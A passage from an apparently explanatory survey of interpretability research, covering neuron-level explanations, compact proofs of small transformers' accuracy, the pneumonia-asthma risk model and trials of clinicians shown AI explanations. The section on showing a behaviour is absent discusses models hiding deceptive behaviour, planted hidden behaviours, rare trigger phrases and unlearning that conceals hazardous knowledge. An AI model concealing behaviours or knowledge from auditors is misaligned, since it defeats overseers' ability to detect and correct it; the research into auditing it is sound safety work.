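| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These figures don't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. But they matter for explaining a whole prediction, because 286,000 neurons would be too many to follow even if each had a clear label. A Bayesian network with clear tables can also be too large to follow.

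Research at Anthropic partly supports using neurons as units of interpretation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

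They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate numbers into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some of the data used to compute the J-lens are very noisy, and present an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A better lens may therefore reveal meaning in a neuron that looked meaningless, or show that a neuron's meaning is less clear than it seemed.

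### Showing that a behaviour is absent

A regulator or a hospital may care less about why a model gave one answer than about whether it will ever behave in a specific way, such as deceiving its users. Could examining its internals certify that it won't? In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads related work at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that it should be one of several layers of defence, because no foreseeable method would be reliable enough alone.

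Researchers' access to a model's internals is a good reason for optimism. They can record every activation, change any of them, and run the model on any input they like. A model that has learned to keep something out of its written reasoning may still represent it internally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

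The same experiments suggest that a model can retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although a test of the models' answers would have suggested that it was gone.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a trigger phrase occurs in one text in a million, the activations of the neurons that respond to it could be among the weak 92.2% on nearly every other text, and switching those neurons off would barely change the average loss. They could equally be among the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata can't yet explain. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one original hope for the field was to anticipate problems before anyone encountered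 them, including in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions based on the texts researchers happened to run are least reliable in those situations.

The large research teams have moved towards the more modest view of their work, at least in practice. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models' unwritten reasoning and finding the causes of past incidents. Lindsey attributes this shift to the urgency of current safety work, so it isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible.

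Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find it 80% of the time if it were there and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it weren't. After a clean audit, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

That is a real improvement, and other independent evidence could lower the probability further. But the result depends on the 80% detection rate, which researchers can measure only on behaviours they planted themselves. If the audit found naturally occurring behaviours just 20% of the time, a clean result would leave the probability at about 8.6%. American bank guidance, which a later section covers, excludes generative AI for now and so does not address the question. A guarantee for every possible input would require a proof, and the next section works through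 one for a very small transformer.

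## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from an account of how it works

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is, even if no one understands how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether an account of how a network works makes a much shorter proof possible. This is the clearest attempt so far to turn an explanation of a transformer into a formal guarantee.

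The experiment used 151 transformers, each trained from a different random seed to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, no neurons, and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right.

The statement to prove is a lower bound on accuracy:

accuracy over all 64⁴ possible inputs ≥ b

Each proof consists of a computation that produces b from a model's weights and a written argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The account of the mechanism guides the design of the computation, but the argument doesn't assume the account is true. A wrong account can therefore lead to a uselessly low b, but not to a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation, and its tightness by how close b came to the true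 accuracy.

### From 16.8 million inputs to 262,000 combinations

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and gives its exact accuracy. This takes about a minute, according to Gross in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025). But each extra number in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers would have about 10³⁶ of them.

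To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how one of the models does the task, then checked that the others do it the same way. Attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. The order of the numbers hardly matters. If the input is 7, 40, 39, 12, then 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The model copies the numbers in proportion to these weights, so 40 gets the highest score.

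The first shortcut needs only part of this account. Because attention produces a weighted average, the model must, roughly, be right on an input if it is right on every simpler input made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 7, 40, 39, 12, the simpler inputs include 39, 40, 39, 12 and 7, 40, 7, 12. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and third number. Checking them all, and assuming the worst order for each, proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

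Even shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers and have to cover many inputs at once, for example by assuming that every number well below the largest harms the model's output as much as the worst of them. Gross and colleagues devised 100 proofs of this kind, which handle the model's components in different ways.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Any account of a network leaves a remainder, the difference between what the account predicts and what the network computes. Suppose an account predicts how far the right answer's score will be ahead of the best wrong answer's. A short proof can put a limit on the remainder, but there isn't time to work out which remainder goes with which input:

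| Input | Predicted lead | Actual remainder | Actual lead | Lead with the worst remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +2 | 3 | −2 |

The model is right on all four inputs, but a proof that subtracts 3 from every predicted lead guarantees only two of them, an accuracy of 50%. If the account also includes the fact that the remainder is about −2.5 for A and B and about +1.5 for C and D, the predicted leads become 5.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The new remainders lower a lead by at most 0.5, so the proof guarantees all four inputs.

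Gross and colleagues used a similar trick. They separated out the average of a component before assuming the worst about the rest, which doubled the accuracy that one proof guaranteed. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with rounded counts:

| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
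| Shorter proof, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof, without the trick | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Attention reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the remainder | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The third column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely if the account were right. Brute force requires measuring 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

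Proofs that used more of the mechanism were generally shorter, but they guaranteed a lower accuracy. This is clearest in the first two steps. After that, the proofs differ little in length, and reducing attention to its main pattern took more operations, though this simplification should help more in a model with a larger vocabulary.

More faithful accounts also tended to give tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single pattern, the size of each number. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between models. The account was more faithful in models with a higher ratio, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for them. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This is decent evidence that faithfulness matters, but it all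 comes from very similar models.

### How small errors accumulate

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Approximating the product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound worthless. They call the leftover errors structureless noise because they know of no pattern that would show, with little computation, why the errors stay small.

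For example, suppose 100 small errors each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are independent, the total will usually be between −2 and 2. If the right answer is ahead by 5, the model is almost certain to be right. But in the worst case the errors add up to 10, so the proof fails.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for carrying an error limit through a network:

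limit after a layer = K × limit before it + new error in the layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the total error is at most 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten. The actual error might hardly grow, but proving this would require knowing what keeps it small.

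Neurons cause a similar problem even in a single layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, in effect by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. In the model they studied most closely, the error in this approximation was 3–5%. The upper bound they could prove quickly from the weights was 48–70%, because they had no quick way to show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

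### Testing rival explanations

A proof can also show which of two explanations accounts for more of a model's behaviour. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Other researchers had already published two explanations of how such networks do this. When Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, the proof guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The other explanation didn't cover what the neurons compute.

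Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When they inspected those networks, they found that many did deviate from the explanation, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding.

They caution that a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might derive a tighter bound from it. Interventions, which gave the attribution graphs their best support, have the opposite weakness, because they can seem to support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to check one of the older explanations, but on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true. The results again seemed to support it.

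### Language models, one layer at a time

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task, which isn't practical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general method that uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. In principle, the method works for any model that has a crosscoder. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, it gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

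Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80%, but also increased its reconstruction error by about 20%. This suggests that researchers can reduce some of the difficulty by changing how they train their tools.

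In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to check sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins that researchers use to read a model's layers. For a given sentence, they swapped in synonyms and defined a region around the model's internal numbers for the resulting versions. They then proved a limit on how much the stand-in could differ from the layer anywhere in that region.

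The proven limits were large and grew in later layers. Loose proofs can explain only part of this, because searches for bad cases found actual differences that also grew. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify cut its proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, since swapping a single synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

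Each of these guarantees covers one layer and inputs close to one sentence. They could be joined into a proof about the whole model only if each layer's outputs fell inside the region already verified for the next layer. In the layer that Ladner and Althoff studied most closely, the verified region was about five times too small.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) verifies circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is the part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour. A program tries to prove that, for every input in a continuous range, the circuit alone gives an output close to the full network's. Circuits that other methods had found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The guarantee again covers only chosen images and small changes to them.

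### Is accuracy the right thing to guarantee?

A hospital or a bank is more likely to worry about a model's rare, serious failures, and rarely needs to know its accuracy over a precisely defined set of inputs. A lower bound of 95.3% on the number-finding model's accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which it might be wrong, although it actually fails on only about 13,000. The bound also doesn't identify the inputs on which the model fails.

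When Filan raised this objection, Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and find a bound for each. Somebody could therefore give dangerous cases more weight, or require that no input fail, without changing the strategy, though the bounds might get much worse.

The reply is right about weighting, but it depends on somebody being able to specify the inputs and the correct answers formally. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for a safe answer to a patient's question, so it is not yet possible to prove that a model gives one.

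Sampling is often good enough when only average accuracy matters. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.9%. Gross told Filan that the project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way of grading explanations. For example, if an AI system explains another model, people could grade the explanation by the length and tightness of the proof it leads to, which would be hard to fake.

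### Estimates in place of proofs

Another way to handle structureless noise is with a heuristic argument, which does not assume the worst case. It treats the unexplained parts of a network as random unless there is evidence of a pattern. The variances of the 100 errors above add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so by this argument a lead of 5 is safe. This estimate is not guaranteed to hold. If an unusual input made all the errors point the same way, the model would fail, and the failure would not show up in the estimate.

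*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the 2024 proofs. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs, by calculating how the means, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. The researchers tested it on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

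The method did especially well on rare events, which were Filan's concern. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is useless for estimating a probability of one in 570,000, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. The new method's typical error for such events was under 30% of their probability. But the method performs well only when the weights are random, and training gives them structure. Extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

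Even very small trained networks are difficult to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that the center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32. Its standard is much stricter than a lower bound on accuracy, because an explanation has to yield an estimate of the model's performance at least as good as sampling would give for the same amount of computing. For one model with 432 parameters, *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling would be a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still presented meeting this standard as a goal for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

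## A pneumonia risk model that ranked asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on real patients. They had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

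*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Without it, their risk would have been much higher, but a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home.

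The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar faults they hadn't found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because they could see its weight on asthma and change it.

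### One curve per input

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and 46 inputs such as age, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Their model is a generalised additive model with some pairs of inputs added:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fᵢ is a curve that gives a score for every value of one input. The curves can take any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the curve is two numbers. The program first fits the curves, then looks for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the curves miss. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age with cancer, for a total of 56 terms. A person can view each pair as a heat map.

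The scores add up on the log-odds scale, as they did in the naive Bayes scorecard for university admissions. To get a probability, the model calculates 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)). The baseline risk of 10.86% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Being under 50 adds −0.27, and being 86 adds 0.35. If all the other terms are zero, the risk of death is therefore about 9% for the younger patient and 15% for the older one. For two much sicker patients, whose log-odds would be 0 without the age term, the same scores give 43% and 59%. The log-odds differ by 0.62 in both pairs, but the probabilities differ by 6 percentage points in the first pair and 15 in the second.

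Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of nearly 300,000 patients with 3,956 inputs each.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
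| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs beat both, and on readmission it essentially tied with boosted trees. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

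### What the curves revealed

The new model also showed the asthma pattern, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Other oddities came from the records. For example, the heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently coded every normal rate as zero.

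A curve can't show whether a pattern is dangerous. Caruana (2017) notes in the slides for a talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. An insurer can reasonably ask who will die given the usual care, but a hospital needs to know who would die without it. A hospital can't learn this from the data for asthma patients, because so few of them went without the usual care. Recognising the problem required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which was not one of the 46 inputs.

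Even experts can struggle to explain a pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that severe sepsis patients with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of death over 28 days than those without asthma, after adjusting for other differences. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports 22% lower odds of death among Spanish COVID-19 patients with asthma. Earlier treatment might explain these results too, but so might something about the patients themselves. An additive model's asthma term would look the same in either case.

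In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers examined an additive model that finds a type of storm cloud in satellite images. They first attributed a spike in its brightness curve to shadows, but after further checks they traced it to small, low clouds and darker regions.

Readers may also draw different conclusions from similarly accurate models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of additive model on data about reoffending in Florida. One showed no effect of race, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect. The first was designed to favour a few strong inputs, so it could have picked up the same bias through other inputs correlated with race. Both sets of curves accurately described their models, but readers could not determine from either set whether the data contained racial bias.

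### Editing the model

The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a program for redrawing an additive model's curves, and describe using it with a doctor to edit the pneumonia model. Besides removing the asthma effect, they smoothed out a sudden rise of 4.89 percentage points in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87. They also removed an apparent drop after age 100, which was probably due to the small number of patients that old.

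The last of these edits lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. This small loss is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that an edit is right. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as protective should predict their deaths better than a repaired one. Setting the asthma term to zero is also a cautious guess. The correct value for untreated patients is probably positive, but measuring it would mean withholding care.

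Editing the asthma term can also remove only part of the effect. Suppose intensive care lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 for asthma patients in the data. Many of them also wheeze, so training might assign −0.4 to asthma and −0.2 to wheezing. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, patients who wheeze will still get −0.2. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the wheezing term might then include most of the effect, and there would be no asthma term in which a doctor could see it. This is a good reason to follow Caruana's advice to keep potentially problematic inputs in the model.

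*Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains that an input's effect can be moved between its own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction, which is another failure of identifiability. A step called purification fixes this by assigning as much of the effect as possible to the single curves. Without that step, someone could delete the asthma curve and leave much of asthma's effect in a heat map of asthma and age.

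Experts may disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt slightly lower than those with a little more. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought people shouldn't get lower scores for having no debt. Another participant worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer records every edit and shows which groups it affects, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't prevent harmful or malicious changes.

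### Should high-stakes models have to be readable?

The pneumonia case supports Rudin's argument that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The argument depends on accuracy as well as faithfulness. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful columns such as age or income. For example, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Interpretable models can also become more accurate over time, because people notice mistakes in the data and correct them. Rudin saw this in a project on New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%.

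Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This argument is plausible but not a proof. By the same reasoning, the set may also contain several readable models that contradict each other, as Chang and colleagues found.

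Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) describes two arguments from critics who would put accuracy before readability. One is that medicine already accepts treatments and tools that nobody fully understands. The other, which it attributes to London, is that patients' health will suffer if readability reduces accuracy. The second argument is strong when accuracy is tested on what patients need. The test in the pneumonia case didn't measure that, since a model could score well by predicting that asthma patients would survive. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes the more general point that a more accurate system doesn't guarantee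 better outcomes.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that building an accurate interpretable model requires a lot of specialist knowledge, so the real trade-off may be between interpretability and effort. Rudin concedes that the work can be considerable and that many organisations lack the staff for it, but thinks a flawed model would be worse when the stakes are high.

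Recent evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small but not always zero:

- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though the penalty for using a readable one was limited. A second study, of public policy, found no direct trade-off.
- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched the black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly behind the best ones on another.
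- *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

All of these comparisons use tables of data, so they don't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose on images or free text. Researchers usually count additive models as readable, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many current ones are not, because their heat maps for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for anyone to check against expert knowledge. Replacing the heat maps with simple bell-shaped surfaces gave accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets. The readmission model also had too many terms for anyone to study every curve, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients.

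### How far can a model depart from a trusted one?

A simple structure also lets a computer check things that a reader might miss. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start with a reference model that experts already trust, such as an established risk score. They then look for the input on which a new model differs from it most:

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

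Here f is the new model, f₀ is the reference, and D measures the difference between their outputs. C is the certification set, which should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely.

For an additive model without pairs, the calculation is easy because each input affects only its own curve. Suppose the reference is a small decision tree that gives a 5% risk of death to everyone under 50 without cancer. In the new model, the baseline is −2.1, and the other scores for this group can vary as follows:

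| Input | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Temperature | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Breathing rate | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The highest possible total is −2.1 − 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = −0.5, a risk of 38%. The lowest is −2.7, or 6%. The new model therefore differs from the reference by at most 33 percentage points in this group, and the calculation also identifies the patient with the largest difference. The program repeats this for each group in the tree. If each curve has 100 steps, it checks 300 values per group instead of a million combinations.

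Two decision trees are also easy to compare. Each divides the inputs into a limited number of groups and makes the same prediction for every input in a group, so the program only has to check the groups that overlap. For random forests, the method may give only upper and lower limits on the maximum deviation.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on American mortgage applications, with a decision tree as the reference. The additive model's predictions were furthest above the tree's for applicants with debt payments above 52% of income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, but the additive model gave them a much higher one because they had asked for preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction. The additive model gave much lower chances than the tree to applicants with low incomes and loans as large as the value of the property. Here the tree was probably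 too crude, since it gave everyone in a broad group the same 65%. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has a fault.

The guarantee covers inputs that no test set contains. For linear and additive models, the largest deviation was greater when the certification set extended beyond the test cases. But the certification set may include impossible combinations of inputs, which can make the maximum unrealistically large. The published method for additive models doesn't cover terms for pairs of inputs, and Wei and colleagues left them out of their experiments, so the method wouldn't apply directly to the full pneumonia model, which includes them.

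The choice of reference model matters most. The logistic regression from the 1990s had also learned that asthma lowers risk. If a hospital used it as the reference without correcting that weight, the two models' predictions for asthma patients could match closely and both be wrong.

A readable approximation of a black box doesn't provide the same guarantee. Its distance from the reference may be easy to compute, but the guarantee would also require a proof of how far the black box can differ from the approximation. Wei and colleagues knew of no post-hoc method that guarantees such a limit for every input. They left the comparison of two neural networks to future work.

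## Clinicians shown explanations, and the American rule on medical software

The researchers who spotted the asthma problem had time to study their whole pneumonia model. A clinician usually sees one prediction for one patient, perhaps with an explanation. Part of American law on medical software depends on whether that clinician can judge the software's advice independently. Several trials provide evidence on whether explanations help.

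### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

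The first two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps highlighting the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on most.

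| Help from AI | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI. The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have.

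The heatmaps strongly hinted that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers had trained one model to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Many clinicians didn't use this information to reject the model's advice. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice.

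The results may not hold on a hospital ward, because the survey was online and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians with more training in reading heatmaps might also do better.

### Mixed results in other trials

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) reviews 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) is a meta-analysis of randomised trials of AI decision support in general, and does not report the effect of explanations separately.

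In some studies, the prediction provides most of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this second increase wasn't significant.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found much the same when ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's estimates and 14.3 with explanations too, though again the last improvement wasn't statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model's own average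 error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by relying on it completely.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Compared with working alone, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning, by 5.0 with a diagnosis and little or no explanation, and by 2.5 with a ranked list of five diagnoses. Only the first increase was significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis.

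Some of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. However, that restriction also removed cases where the format could have mattered most.

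Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch a model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice offer little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. With the ranked list of diagnoses, they gave its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Across the formats, the correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

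Explanations may be riskier for patients than for doctors. In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of skin diagnoses on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model increased over-reliance among the public, while the physicians were more resilient. After a journal published the study, Xu told MIT that the same explanation can help an expert but mislead a beginner.

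### How much do clinicians over-rely on AI?

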